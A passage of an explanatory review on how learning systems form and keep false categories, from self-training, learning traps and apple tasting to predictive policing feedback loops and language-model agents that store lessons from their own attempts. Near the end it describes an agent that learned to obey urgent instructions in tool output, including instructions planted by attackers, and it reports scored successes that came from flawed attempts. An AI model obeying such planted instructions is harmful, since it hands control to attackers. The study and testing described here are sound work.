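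The base rate is hard to learn from positive and unlabeled data alone. If 19% of the unlabeled patches look like the stored hazards, all of that 19% might be hazardous, or some might be harmless ground that looks the same. The formula also assumes that the stored members are correct and typical of the whole category. The first assumption is false for the memory of patches before each jam, because 90% of it is harmless ground.

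### Classes that the model has no name for

A classifier with several categories has negative examples for each one, but it may have no examples of things that fit none of them. Its probabilities have to add up to 1 across those categories. If the robot's only categories are gravel, mud and grass, the classifier has to treat a photograph of snow as one of the three. If gravel is the best match, self-training can use it as the pseudo-label, and the gravel category starts to include snow.

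Oliver, Odena and colleagues tested this in 2018, in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*. They trained classifiers to recognize the six animal classes in CIFAR-10 and added unlabeled images from four classes. They varied how many of those four were animal classes, and in the extreme case all four were vehicles. Adding unlabeled images from classes outside the six could make a classifier less accurate than one trained on the labeled images alone.

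Most tests of self-training don't reveal this problem, because researchers usually create the unlabeled set by removing labels from a dataset whose classes they already know. A robot's unlabeled photographs may include objects that belong to none of the known classes.

Open-set methods let a model reject images that belong to none of its known classes. In *OpenMatch* (2021), Saito, Kim and Saenko train a separate yes-or-no classifier for each known class. If the classifier for an image's most likely class rejects it, OpenMatch treats the image as an outlier and gives it no pseudo-label. The remaining images go through FixMatch as usual. On CIFAR-10, OpenMatch was better than a model trained with full labels at detecting kinds of outliers that were absent from its unlabeled data.

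These methods make it safer to use mixed data, but they still rely on the model's own guess about which images to exclude. OpenMatch also trains its yes-or-no classifiers to make confident predictions on unlabeled images, so a confirmation loop can form there too. Rejecting snow images keeps them out of the "gravel" category but doesn't show whether snow jams wheels.

### When categories narrow instead

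Several remedies for widening can exclude too much. The algorithm that Murphy and Curran tested discards any word or pattern that is assigned to more than one category in the same round. This keeps out many errors, but also words with two legitimate meanings, such as "French", which is a nationality and a language. Murphy and Curran consider the loss acceptable when text is plentiful and precision matters most, but a serious problem when categories overlap heavily. NELL's designers allowed exceptions for this reason. Duarte and Maret (2016), in *Toward a new instances of NELL*, give the example of politicians, who may also be professors, astronauts or celebrities.

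A strict confidence threshold can also shrink a category to its most typical members. One category may narrow while another widens, as in the FixMatch run that labeled most frogs as birds.

The rule for adding members also affects how broad a category becomes. A program that must add five terms every round will add wrong ones when it runs out of right ones. NELL had no such quota, but it kept searching for planets after it had found the real ones, and proposed "counter earth" and "asteroid ida". A program that adds a member only when the evidence meets a fixed standard can stop, although it may stop before it has found all the right ones.

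The building-site robot's hazard category could become too broad or too narrow. If the robot labels the ten patches before each jam as hazards, the category will include harmless ground. If it waits for three jams on similar ground, the category may never include a rare hazard, and leaving doubtful ground unlabeled doesn't determine whether it is hazardous. Further driving can reveal that the category is too narrow, because the robot will cross the missing hazard and jam again. Driving is less likely to reveal that the category is too broad if the robot avoids everything in it.

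## Why does acting on a wrong category keep it in place?

If the building-site robot wrongly labels grass hazardous, it drives around grass and never records the safe crossings that would correct the label. A hazard it wrongly labels safe, however, will soon jam a wheel and expose the error. This is one-sided feedback, in which the agent observes outcomes only for the cases it acts on.

One unlucky outcome can make an agent avoid something good. Suppose a recruiter hires one person from each of two groups, and 80% of the people in each group would do the job well. There is a 32% chance that one hire succeeds and the other fails. If the recruiter then hires only from the group with the better record, that group's recorded success rate will settle near 80%, while the other group's stays at zero. The opposite mistake corrects itself, because if a weak group's first hire happens to succeed, the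 recruiter keeps hiring from that group and soon sees the failures. Denrell and March named this asymmetry the hot stove effect in 2001.

### A trap with no bad luck in it

False avoidance can also arise when every outcome is predictable. In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) studied learning traps, which are false beliefs that stay stable despite long experience. Participants saw cartoon bees that varied in four features, such as spots or stripes and the presence of antennae, and chose whether to approach each bee for honey or avoid it. Approaching a friendly bee earned one point, and approaching a dangerous bee lost three. Participants who avoided a bee earned no points and did not find out whether it was dangerous.

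A bee was dangerous only if it had one particular combination of two features. If that combination was spots and antennae, for example, four of the 16 possible bees were dangerous.

| Rule | Bees approached | Stings | Points per 16 bees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid bees with both spots and antennae | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Avoid all bees with spots | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Someone who avoids all spotted bees gives up a third of the honey but never gets stung, so the rule seems to work perfectly. *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2024) reports that about 45% of the participants in the 2018 study ended up with a one-feature rule like this, and only about 20% learned the correct rule. Most participants learned the correct rule when they also saw the outcomes for bees they had avoided, according to *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?* (Li, Gureckis and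 Hayes, 2021), so it was not too hard to learn.

Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, explain how a learner comes to rely on one feature when two matter. After a few stings, a learner looks for a feature that the stinging bees share and settles on spots. The learner then pays less attention to antennae, so spotted bees with and without antennae start to look alike. Since some of them sting, the learner avoids all spotted bees and no longer meets the ones without antennae, which would show that antennae matter.

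They tested this account by simulating a learner that shifts its attention toward useful features. The learner fell into the trap when it saw outcomes only for the bees it approached, but not when it saw the same number of outcomes for randomly chosen bees. The trap therefore came from which outcomes were missing, not how many. Turning off the shifts in attention also removed the trap, but the learner then took longer to recognize dangerous bees. With full feedback, selective attention improved its performance. Liu, Newell and colleagues (2024) similarly found, in a study of 75 people, that those whose attention narrowed early were more likely to fall into a trap.

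The trap also distorts people's estimates of the base rate. In an experiment with 101 people, Rich and Gureckis asked what percentage of beehives were dangerous. The true figure was 25%. Participants who saw every outcome estimated 28% on average, and those who saw outcomes only for the hives they approached estimated 36%, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

A trapped learner can also miss a change in the world. In *Learning traps lead to change blindness in dynamic environments*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2023) waited 64 trials, then changed which bees were dangerous without telling the participants. For 21 participants, the change affected only bees that they were already avoiding because of a one-feature rule. None of them noticed, and 19 kept the same rule for the remaining 96 trials. Of the participants who had learned the correct rule before the change,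 69% noticed it.

### What helps people escape

Remedies that seemed promising in simulation were hard to put into practice. In their 2015 simulations, Rich and Gureckis tried to keep attention from narrowing by giving each bee distinctive details or randomly hiding some of its features. After 64 trials, the distinctive details helped only slightly, and hiding features made performance worse. After 320 trials, both helped, and the distinctive details worked nearly as well as full feedback. But in their 2018 experiments, people still fell into the trap despite several interventions that should have reduced it.

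Li and colleagues had more success by reversing the payoffs. Participants now lost one point for approaching three-quarters of the bees and gained three only for approaching those with the special combination. The odds that a participant ended with the correct rule rather than a one-feature rule were about eight times higher than with the original payoffs, although the plausible range runs from three to 24. Li and colleagues attribute this to people paying more attention to losses. But the reversal also changed the kind of mistake that a one-feature rule produces. Someone who approached all eight spotted bees would now lose points on four of them, and those losses would be evidence that the rule was wrong.

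Watching someone else can also help, even without seeing what happens to them. Budiono and colleagues let trapped participants continue the task while watching a partner's choices, which a computer program generated. A partner who followed the correct rule approached some of the bees that the participant was wrongly avoiding. A partner trapped by the other feature did too, because someone who avoids all bees with antennae still approaches spotted bees without them. In a further experiment, participants also read a description of the partner's rule. The table shows how many participants escaped the trap and learned the correct rule.

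| Partner | Saw choices only | Saw choices and read the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the correct rule | about a third | 80% |
| Followed the other one-feature rule | under 10% | over 30% |
| No partner | 0% | 0% |

These groups were small, with between 19 and 32 people each. The partner's choices could only suggest that a bee might be safe, and the participant still had to risk approaching one. Some copied the partner instead of testing the idea. Of those who read the other one-feature rule, more than 15% adopted it and so moved from one trap to another. (The building-site robot could learn more from a second robot, because the two could share outcomes as well as routes.)

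### Why children fall into the trap less often

In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task*, Liquin and Gopnik (2022) gave a simpler version of the task to 64 children aged four to seven and 45 adults. Players chose whether to put blocks on a machine. Blocks with one combination of color and pattern were bad. A good block earned a star or sticker, and a bad one lost the player two. During the first four trials, players also guessed whether each block was good before they saw the result.

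Children and adults made similar guesses, but children were more likely to try a block they expected to be bad. The estimated chance of trying one was 76% for four- and five-year-olds, 29% for six- and seven-year-olds and 6% for adults. Children were also more likely to learn the correct rule, but their advantage was not statistically reliable when they had to apply the rule to blocks of a new color.

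In another experiment, Liquin and Gopnik did not let players choose which blocks to try, to test whether the evidence explained the difference. Some players saw results for all four kinds of block, as a typical young child would. Others saw only three kinds, as a typical adult would, so the one-feature and two-feature rules fit their results equally well. The table shows the share of players who gave the correct answer for every kind of block.

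| Players | Saw all four kinds | Saw three kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged four and five | 59% | 16% |
| Adults | 43% | 6% |

Adults and children both learned much better from the evidence that children collect than from the evidence that adults collect. But collecting the extra evidence reduced the children's rewards. When players chose for themselves, the youngest children finished with 8.8 stickers on average, while adults finished with 11.2 stars. The game lasted only 16 blocks, which left little time to benefit from a better rule. A player who applied the correct rule perfectly would earn one more point for every four blocks than with a one-feature rule, and so would make up the difference in about ten more blocks. The youngest children might have needed longer, because they often put bad blocks on the machine even after an experimenter had explained the rule.

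### Apple tasting

Computer scientists call learning from one-sided feedback "apple tasting." A learner looks at apples one at a time and decides whether to taste or discard each one. It finds out whether an apple is good or rotten only by tasting it. It makes a mistake if it tastes a rotten apple or discards a good one. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a spam filter. If the user never looks in the spam folder, the filter gets no correction for a good email it put there.

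Helmbold and colleagues showed in 2000 how to turn a learner designed for full feedback into one that can cope with apple tasting. As Raman and colleagues state the result, the expected number of mistakes is at most

M₊ + 2√(T × M₋).

T is the number of apples. M₊ is the largest number of rotten apples that the original learner would taste if it saw every outcome, and M₋ is the largest number of good apples it would discard under the same conditions. The result assumes that some rule available to the learner classifies every apple correctly.

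Suppose a learner with full feedback makes at most ten mistakes of each kind, or 20 in total. With one-sided feedback over 10,000 apples, the limit rises to 10 + 2√100,000, or about 642. M₊ stays at 10 because tasting a rotten apple always reveals the mistake. The increase comes from good apples that the learner discards without finding out, and from mistakes it makes while checking for them.

### The price of occasional random trials

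The remedy is to taste a small random share of the apples that the learner would otherwise discard. Let p be that share, and suppose the learner keeps its rule until an outcome contradicts it. If the rule wrongly discards a kind of good apple, the learner will on average meet about 1/p such apples before it tastes one and corrects the rule. With M₋ corrections to make, it discards up to about M₋/p good apples. The random trials also lead it to taste up to pT rotten ones. The limit on total mistakes is therefore

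M₊ + M₋/p + pT.

A higher p shortens the wait for each correction but wastes more trials. The sum is smallest when p = √(M₋/T), which gives the formula above. With the same numbers as before, the best p is 3.2%.

| Share of discards tasted at random | Limit on good apples discarded | Limit on rotten apples tasted in random trials | Limit on all mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2,000 | 50 | 2,060 |
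| 1% | 1,000 | 100 | 1,110 |
| 3.2% | 316 | 316 | 642 |
| 10% | 100 | 1,000 | 1,110 |

With no random trials, a single false belief could last for all 10,000 apples. But the calculation unrealistically treats all the robot's mistakes as equally bad. If a jam is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary detour, the best rate of random trials falls to about 0.3%, and the robot avoids a safe kind of ground about 316 times on average before trying it. Cautious systems therefore keep false alarms longer, even when they explore at the best rate. An engineer also has to estimate M₋ and T in advance to choose that rate.

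The difficulty depends heavily on which answer brings feedback. Raman and colleagues compare two problems with an unlimited number of apple varieties. If exactly one variety is rotten, the learner can taste everything until it finds that variety, making at most one mistake. If exactly one variety is good, a learner with full feedback could still make at most one mistake, but with one-sided feedback the number of mistakes grows in proportion to √T. They prove that, when some available rule is perfect, the worst-case number of mistakes must either stay below a fixed limit, grow with √T, or grow in proportion to T.

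An agent can also concentrate its random trials where they are most useful. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (Grant and Leslie, 2021) examines Thompson sampling, in which the agent keeps a probability for each possible rule. For each case, the agent draws one rule at random according to those probabilities and acts as if that rule were true. If the robot thinks there is a 10% chance that wet grass is safe enough to cross, it will cross wet grass about one time in ten. It will almost never test ground it has good reason to think hazardous. The trials become rarer as evidence builds up.

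Grant and Leslie prove that, with d numerical features, the expected extra loss compared with always knowing the best rule grows no faster than √(dT log T). In their simulations, a practical approximation of the method did better than earlier ones. The proof assumes that the true rule is among those the learner considers, so it doesn't cover a learner that has stopped noticing antennae when the true rule depends on them.

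### Choosing which case to try next

A robot with a map of the whole site can also choose the order in which it tests the ground. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) analyzes a learner that sees all n cases in advance and picks which one to judge next. The paper gives the example of a company that adaptively chooses which job applicants to interview to learn which features of an application matter.

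Suppose ground is safe whenever its firmness exceeds an unknown cutoff. If the robot can choose the order in which it judges patches of ground, it can start with the firmest and work down until it jams. It then knows that all softer ground is hazardous, so it makes only one mistake. If it has to judge patches as they come, the worst possible order can make it wrong on a fixed share of them, however many it sees.

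Choosing the order does not help with every category. If only one of an unlimited number of kinds of ground is safe, the learner cannot work out which one from the hazardous kinds, and the number of mistakes still grows roughly with √n. Devale and colleagues prove that four growth patterns are possible when some available rule is perfect. The number of mistakes can stay below a fixed limit, grow without limit but no faster than the logarithm of n, grow roughly with √n, or grow in proportion to n. When no available rule is perfect, only the last two patterns are possible, and they describe how many more mistakes the learner makes than the best available rule.

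### When random trials leave the wrong ranking

Random trials can fail if the agent averages their results with outcomes from easier or harder situations. *Learning to Choose with Categories* (Jehiel and Satpathy, 2026) models a learner that keeps one average score for each category. The learner's preferences affect which members of the category it samples, and therefore the average.

Suppose the robot scores each crossing from 0 to 10. On half of its trips, it can choose between gravel, which scores 6, and grass, which scores 7. On a quarter of its trips only gravel is open, and on the other quarter only grass is open. Both of these routes run through a rough part of the site, where gravel and grass each score 2.

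If the robot starts out preferring gravel, it takes gravel whenever it has a choice. Its average for gravel is (0.5 × 6 + 0.25 × 2) / 0.75, or about 4.7. It crosses grass only in the rough part, so its average for grass is 2. These averages make the preference for gravel look correct, even though grass is better whenever the robot can choose. If the robot had started out preferring grass, its records would have supported that preference just as well.

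Now suppose the robot tries grass on a random 5% of the trips where both gravel and grass are open. Its average score for grass rises only to about 2.5, because most of its recorded grass crossings are still from the rough part. To get the correct scores of 6 for gravel and 7 for grass, the robot would have to compare them only on trips where both were open.

Acting on a preference can also undermine it. If both kinds of ground score 9 on the trips where only one is open, a robot that prefers gravel records an average of 7 for gravel and 9 for grass. Jehiel and Satpathy prove that under conditions like these the learner comes to value both categories equally and keeps choosing both. With three or more categories, its preferences can also cycle forever.

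### When acting creates the confirming records

When an agent avoids something it has wrongly categorized, it doesn't collect the records that would contradict the error. In other systems, the agent's presence produces records that seem to confirm its belief. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) examines an example of this. Police find more crime where they patrol, so a program that sends patrols to places with many recorded crimes helps create the records it uses next.

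They model the process as an urn of colored balls, with one color for each of two districts:

1. Draw a ball at random, send the day's patrol to the district with that color, and put the ball back.
2. If the patrol finds a crime, add another ball of the same color.
3. Repeat the next day.

Suppose the two districts have the same crime rate, but past records give District A six balls and District B four. District A gets 60% of the patrols at first, so on average it also supplies 60% of the new balls, and its share of patrols has no tendency to move toward half. In each run, that share drifts up or down by chance before it settles, and in about three-quarters of runs it settles above half.

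Unequal crime rates make the outcome more extreme. Suppose a patrol finds a crime on 12% of days in District A and 10% of days in District B. Dividing patrols in proportion to crime would send 54.5% of them to District A. The table shows the expected share of new balls that go to District A.

| District A's current share of balls | Share of new balls without correction | Share of new balls with correction |
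|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| 70% | 73.7% | 54.5% |
| 90% | 91.5% | 54.5% |

Without correction, District A's share of the new balls is always higher than its share of the existing ones. In the long run, almost all patrols go to District A, even though its crime rate is only slightly higher.

The correction makes the program less likely to keep a record from a district that it patrols often. When a patrol finds a crime, the program adds a ball with a probability equal to the other district's current share. At a 70–30 split, District A's expected daily addition is 0.7 × 0.12 × 0.3 = 0.0252, and District B's is 0.3 × 0.10 × 0.7 = 0.0210. Both products include the patrol shares, 0.7 and 0.3, so they differ only because of the crime rates. The same is true at any other split, so District A's share of the urn settles at 54.5%.

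This has the same purpose as the importance weighting in USHER, and it works only if both districts keep receiving some patrols. Ensign and colleagues also considered crimes that residents report. These reports weaken the feedback loop, but removing it still requires a correction for the crimes that patrols discover.

The building-site robot would make this mistake if it ranked areas by their total number of jams instead of by jams per crossing.

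### Language models that form their own group biases

Language models can also develop false categories through their own choices. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (2025) adapts a psychology experiment in which a decision-maker repeatedly assigns jobs to members of invented groups and sees how each assignment turns out. The groups do not differ in ability, and because they are invented, the model cannot have learned stereotypes about them from its training text.

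The models nevertheless began to sort the groups into different jobs. An early success gave them a reason to choose the same group for that job again, which left them with little evidence about the others. The models segregated the groups more than human participants did, and newer and larger models did so more strongly. Removing existing stereotypes from a model would not prevent this, because the bias forms while the model is working. Explicitly rewarding the models for exploration reduced the sorting more reliably than the other remedies tested.

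## What happens when language-model agents write lessons from their own results?

If a language-model agent keeps written notes, it can carry a false category that it formed during one task into later ones.

### Learning through notes

Many language-model agents learn while the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, stay fixed. They change what they do by reading their own notes, in a cycle of five steps:

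1. The agent attempts a task, such as changing a meeting in a calendar app.
2. It finds out whether it succeeded, either from a program that checks the result or from a model's judgment.
3. A language model reads the record of the attempt and writes a lesson.
4. The agent stores the lesson, sometimes along with the full record.
5. When a new task resembles the old one, software adds the lesson to the text that the model reads before it acts.

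A useful lesson has a condition as well as an instruction, and the condition defines a category. *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that a calendar agent should edit the existing event instead of creating a new one if a request mentions the word "reschedule". The target category is requests for which editing is right, but the condition covers every request that contains the word, including those where the user wants to add a second event, cancel one, or change only a reminder.

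Retrieval adds another chance of error, because software or a model has to decide which lessons fit the new task. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this step on 752 web tasks. The system picked a lesson from the same kind of task 75% of the time when the memory held one, but it still picked a lesson 38% of the time when the memory held no match. As a result, 273 tasks received a matching lesson and about 148 received a lesson that didn't match. Some of those 148 lessons may still have been useful, since a lesson counted as a match only if both tasks came from the same template.

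### How a deleted rule can return

In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe how a faulty rule can return after it is deleted, which they call error reproduction. The rule influences an attempt, the agent stores a record of that attempt, and a model later infers the same rule from the record.

Suppose an agent follows the "reschedule" rule on 20 tasks, and editing happens to be right for most of them. If an engineer then notices that the rule is faulty and deletes it, the memory still contains 20 records in which the agent saw the word "reschedule" and edited an event. A model that summarizes those records may well write the rule again. Similarly, deleting a single wrong word from NELL's lists would not have been enough.

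Wang and colleagues divide a single round of rule writing into three probabilities. The first, q, is the chance that the model summarizes at least one attempt made with a faulty rule in view. Given such an attempt, α is the chance that the new rule is faulty, and η is the chance that the agent then stores that faulty rule. The chance of all three events is

q × α × η.

If the three values are 50%, 40% and 90%, for example, their product is 18%. An engineer can reduce it at any stage, by leaving out the affected records, improving the summaries or rejecting faulty rules. The formula doesn't imply that errors multiply over time. A high α would show that the old rule was to blame only if models wrote fewer faulty rules from unaffected records.

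### Discarding rules after use

To stop agents from reusing faulty rules directly, Wang and colleagues built an agent that stores its attempts and their outcomes but no rules. For each new task, it retrieves a few similar attempts. It either reads them as they are or has a model turn them into guidance, which it deletes after the task. The guidance can describe successful actions, lay out a plan or list mistakes to avoid. A selector chooses among these options based on how well each worked on similar tasks.

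The researchers tested this agent on household tasks described in text (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and elementary science experiments (ScienceWorld), using three open-weight models. After each agent had gone through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, they froze its memory and tested it on new tasks. The table shows the average over the nine combinations of model and benchmark.

| What the agent keeps | Tasks completed |
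|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Rules | 49.0% |
| Attempts and rules | 49.3% |
| Attempts | 53.5% |
| Attempts, with rules discarded after use | 59.9% |

Stored rules did better than no memory in all nine combinations, but usually did worse than stored attempts. Adding rules to stored attempts lowered the average by about four points.

More than one thing could explain why the last method did better than stored attempts, since it also writes guidance for each task and chooses how to use its records. A more direct test compared two versions that both wrote such guidance, one that discarded it after the task and one that kept it for later retrieval.

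| Model and benchmark | Rules discarded | Rules kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Keeping the rules reduced success every time. With the rules kept, Llama did no better on ALFWorld than it did with no memory, when it completed 29.3% of the tasks.

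These results show that keeping rules did harm, but not that error reproduction caused it. To look for evidence that it did, Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as seemingly harmful if success was at least five points lower on tasks where the agent had retrieved it. In most of six settings, a rule was more likely to be flagged if the agent had seen a flagged rule during some of the attempts the new rule was drawn from. The largest difference was 55 percentage points. But an agent may retrieve certain rules mainly for hard tasks, and those rules would then be flagged whether or not they were faulty. The researchers also lacked the group sizes needed to judge how reliable the differences were. They state that the audit cannot establish a causal effect.

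A separate experiment shows that a rule's content can affect an agent's performance right away. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of rules, one correct and one incorrect, for 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone apps. Qwen3-Coder-Next completed 23% of the tasks without rules, 40% with the correct ones and 20% with the incorrect ones. The experiment did not test whether the incorrect rules led to new ones.

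Having a strong model review the rules helped in one case but not in another. When GPT-5.5 screened each rule before storage, the success rate of an agent that relied on stored rules rose from 38.7% to 46.0% on WebShop. When the researchers gave the screened rules to the agent that normally discards its rules, its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%, which suggests that rules that seem sound to a reviewer can still mislead an agent.

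### Testing a lesson before storing it

Tang and colleagues therefore test what a lesson does to the agent's behavior before they let the agent keep it. They began with a diagnostic study of ordinary lessons. After each task the agent wrote a lesson, and the researchers compared its performance with and without that lesson on four groups of tasks:

- the original task and slight variations of it
- other tasks that call for the same behavior
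- tasks that look similar but call for different behavior
- tasks that the agent could already solve

Many lessons helped with tasks that called for the same behavior but hurt performance on the lookalikes. Broad lessons with few stated conditions did more harm than specific ones, both on the lookalikes and on tasks the agent could already solve. The harm also grew as the agent stored more lessons, especially when it kept every lesson that improved the original task. That rule, though a natural choice, doesn't test how widely a lesson should apply.

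In the method that followed, a model writes each lesson in four parts: a condition, a change in behavior, an expected effect and a way for a program to check the result. The agent then applies the lesson temporarily and must meet three requirements before storing it.

| Test cases | Number | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks that meet the condition | 8 | Average score rises by at least 3 points |
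| Tasks chosen to expose an overly broad condition | 16 | Failures on at most 5% |
| Tasks the agent already solves | 16 | Average loss of at most 1 point |

A lesson has to pass all 16 of the cases designed to expose a broad condition, because even one failure is a rate of 6.25%, which is too high. But a lesson that fails on 10% of such cases would still pass all 16 about 19% of the time (0.9¹⁶). An engineer would need 59 cases without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%. Tang and colleagues prove a guarantee for a stricter test that allows for this uncertainty, but what they describe as their main test uses the simple percentages.

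With the model DeepSeek-V3.1, Tang and colleagues' agent completed 78.8% of AppWorld's goals and 39.8% of WebArena's website tasks. ACE, an earlier method in which the agent keeps revising its written instructions, reached 68.2% and 26.4% with the same model. The next table shows what happened when Tang and colleagues removed or replaced parts of their method. They counted a stored lesson as harmful if it reduced performance on tasks outside the test.

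| Version | AppWorld | WebArena | Harmful lessons among those stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 78.8% | 39.8% | 3.6% |
| Without the cases that expose broad conditions | 75.8% | 37.4% | 10.6% |
| Language model judges the results | 74.1% | 36.7% | 9.4% |
| Without narrowing of conditions | 75.4% | 37.1% | 4.4% |

Without the cases that expose broad conditions, the share of harmful lessons nearly tripled, while task success fell by only two or three points. An engineer who tracked only task success could easily miss the increase in harmful lessons. In one run, the agent stored 104 of 380 proposed lessons and rejected 101 others that it would have stored if it had tested only for improvement.

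The method takes a lot of computation, since a single task can produce three lessons with 40 test cases each. It also works only where a program can check the outcome.

### What a narrower condition recovers

A lesson that fails the test may still contain good advice. If a simple change to its condition would exclude most of the failures, Tang and colleagues' method narrows the condition once and repeats the test. For the calendar rule, the new condition required exactly one matching event and an explicit request from the user to change its time.

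| | Any request with "reschedule" | Narrowed condition |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain on suitable tasks | 10.4% | 7.6% |
| Failures on cases that expose a broad condition | 3 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Average loss on tasks already solved | 2.7% | 0.8% |

The narrower rule kept 73% of the gain and passed the test. Without the narrowing step, the agent would have had to reject the rule and lose the whole gain. Narrowing mainly saves useful lessons, since the test would reject the faulty ones anyway. This explains why removing that step lowered success on AppWorld by 3.4 points but hardly changed the share of harmful lessons.

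The repeated test is convincing only on new cases. A condition written to exclude three known failures will pass when tested on those three, which is why the mathematical guarantee assumes new cases.

Some lessons have no suitable narrower version. In one example, the agent learned to follow urgent instructions in a tool's output. This sped up several tasks, but the agent failed on 5 of the 16 cases, which included instructions planted by an attacker. No simple condition separated the genuine instructions from the planted ones, so the agent rejected the lesson.

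Tang and colleagues also monitor lessons after storage and stop retrieving those that repeatedly fail to have their expected effect. Without this monitoring, the failure rate in later use rose from 3.1% to 10.6%. Monitoring cannot help much when a lesson tells the agent to avoid something harmless, because an agent that follows the lesson doesn't see what would have happened otherwise.

### Right answers from flawed attempts

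A lesson can also be wrong because the agent succeeded for the wrong reason. The correct answer to some WebArena tasks is "N/A", because the item the user asks for does not exist. In one such task, the agent had to check a user's activity across several projects. It looked at one list, stopped and gave no answer, and the scoring program marked the attempt correct. A model that draws a lesson from this attempt may conclude that checking one list is enough.

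Song and colleagues used a language model to review 7,937 attempts that the scoring program had accepted. The model flagged 412 of them, or about 5%, as lucky, and in 345 of those the agent had given no final answer. Two people then checked a sample. Among the attempts they agreed on, they judged 86 of 94 flagged ones and 3 of 100 unflagged ones to be lucky. If the unflagged sample is typical, the model missed about 200 lucky attempts.

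Their system, Hippo, attempts each task eight times and compares the attempts before writing a lesson. A decision that appears in the successful attempts but not in the failed ones is more likely to have mattered. Hippo then compares the new lesson with similar ones in memory. It drops duplicates, resolves conflicts by stating when each lesson applies, and deletes lessons that the new one replaces. The table shows results on WebArena with GPT-5.6 Sol.

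| How the agent builds its memory | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No memory | 64.2% |
| Separate lesson from each attempt, nothing deleted | 61.3% |
| Lesson from comparing attempts, nothing deleted | 70.1% |
| Lesson from comparing attempts, old lessons repeatedly rewritten | 54.6% |
| Full Hippo | 72.9% |

The agent did worse with lessons drawn from single attempts than with no lessons. It did worse still when lessons were repeatedly rewritten, even though the rewriting started from a better kind of lesson. Lessons drawn from comparing attempts raised success on later tasks by 23 points when most of those attempts had succeeded, but by only 3.3 points when all had failed.

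Replacing the reviewing model with the official success and failure labels lowered success on all five websites, by 1.8 to 8.5 points. The largest drop was on the map website, which had the most "N/A" cases. The reviewing model also supplied written diagnoses of failed attempts, and losing these may explain part of the effect.

### Four hundred tasks in a row

Song and colleagues also ran Hippo and two earlier memory systems, AWM and ReasoningBank, through the same sequence of programming tasks. At intervals they tested each one on the first 50 tasks and on 50 tasks it had never seen. The two earlier systems improved at first, but later scored lower on both sets than the same model without memory.

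After 400 tasks, Hippo solved 86% of the early tasks and 82% of the new ones. The better of the earlier systems solved 62% and 60%. Hippo had 83 stored lessons by then, while AWM had 270 and ReasoningBank had 665. A version of Hippo that never deleted anything solved 72% and 66%, so the deletions seem to account for much of its lead.

The earlier systems may have declined because of misleading lessons, or because useful lessons became harder to find among hundreds of others. The experiment does not separate these explanations, and it covers only one sequence of tasks.

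### Where memory helps

The case for memory is strongest when lessons record specific facts that the model could not have known. On a code-hosting site, the agent had to create a project and add two members. It succeeded in one of eight attempts, partly because a link labeled "Invite team members and collaborators" led to a help page. Hippo stored a lesson that explained the link and described how to add and confirm members. On four similar tasks, the agent failed all eight attempts at each without memory and succeeded every time with the lesson.

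Hippo also improved every model on both WebArena and SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems.

| Model | WebArena: no memory | WebArena: Hippo | SWE-bench Verified: no memory | SWE-bench Verified: Hippo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.2% | 72.9% | 81.5% | 88.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.8% | 42.5% | 62.6% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 39.0% | 46.4% | 74.2% | 81.6% |
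| Qwen3.5-27B | 35.8% | 43.6% | 68.8% | 76.5% |

On WebArena, the reviewing model was given the correct answers when it assessed past attempts, and an agent in normal use could not rely on having them. The model was not given the answers on SWE-bench Verified, where the gains were nearly as large. AWM and ReasoningBank had access to the same answers on WebArena, but with GPT-5.6 Sol they scored within 0.2 points of the results without memory.

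Song and colleagues argue that a memory system should also have to do better than simply retrying tasks. On four of the WebArena sites, GPT-5.6 Sol without memory solved 73.6% of tasks at least once in eight attempts, while Hippo averaged about 72% in a single attempt. Retrying achieves about as much as memory if something outside the agent can identify the successful attempt. Memory improves the first attempt, which matters more when the agent gets only one.

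### Whether agents follow their lessons

A better score doesn't prove that the agent used the advice in its notes. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this by altering stored text and measuring whether performance changed. Removing records of past attempts, or replacing them with records from unrelated tasks, usually reduced success sharply, but doing the same to written lessons usually made little difference.

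The result held even for ReasoningBank, which gives the agent lessons but no records. Removing the lessons reduced success on all four WebArena sites tested. But replacing each lesson with meaningless symbols such as "%$#&" barely reduced success, and sometimes slightly increased it. Some of the benefit may therefore come from having any block of text where the lessons would go.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues give three reasons. Many lessons are too vague to guide a decision, models focus mostly on the current attempt, and models often don't need the lessons for general-knowledge questions. The first may explain why the correct rules in AppWorld helped so much, since GPT-5.5 had written them for the kind of task at hand.

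Lessons still did harm in some cases. The researchers examined tasks that an agent completed without lessons but failed with them. For Qwen3-32B, most of these failures occurred because a lesson distracted the agent from the user's request. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on map tasks, half occurred because the agent accepted a conclusion suggested by a lesson without checking it.

These findings also complicate the case for discarding rules. If agents copy stored attempts more readily than they follow rules, an agent that keeps only its attempts may still repeat the mistakes in them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that errors can spread this way but did not measure how often.

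### Harmless lessons and harmful requests

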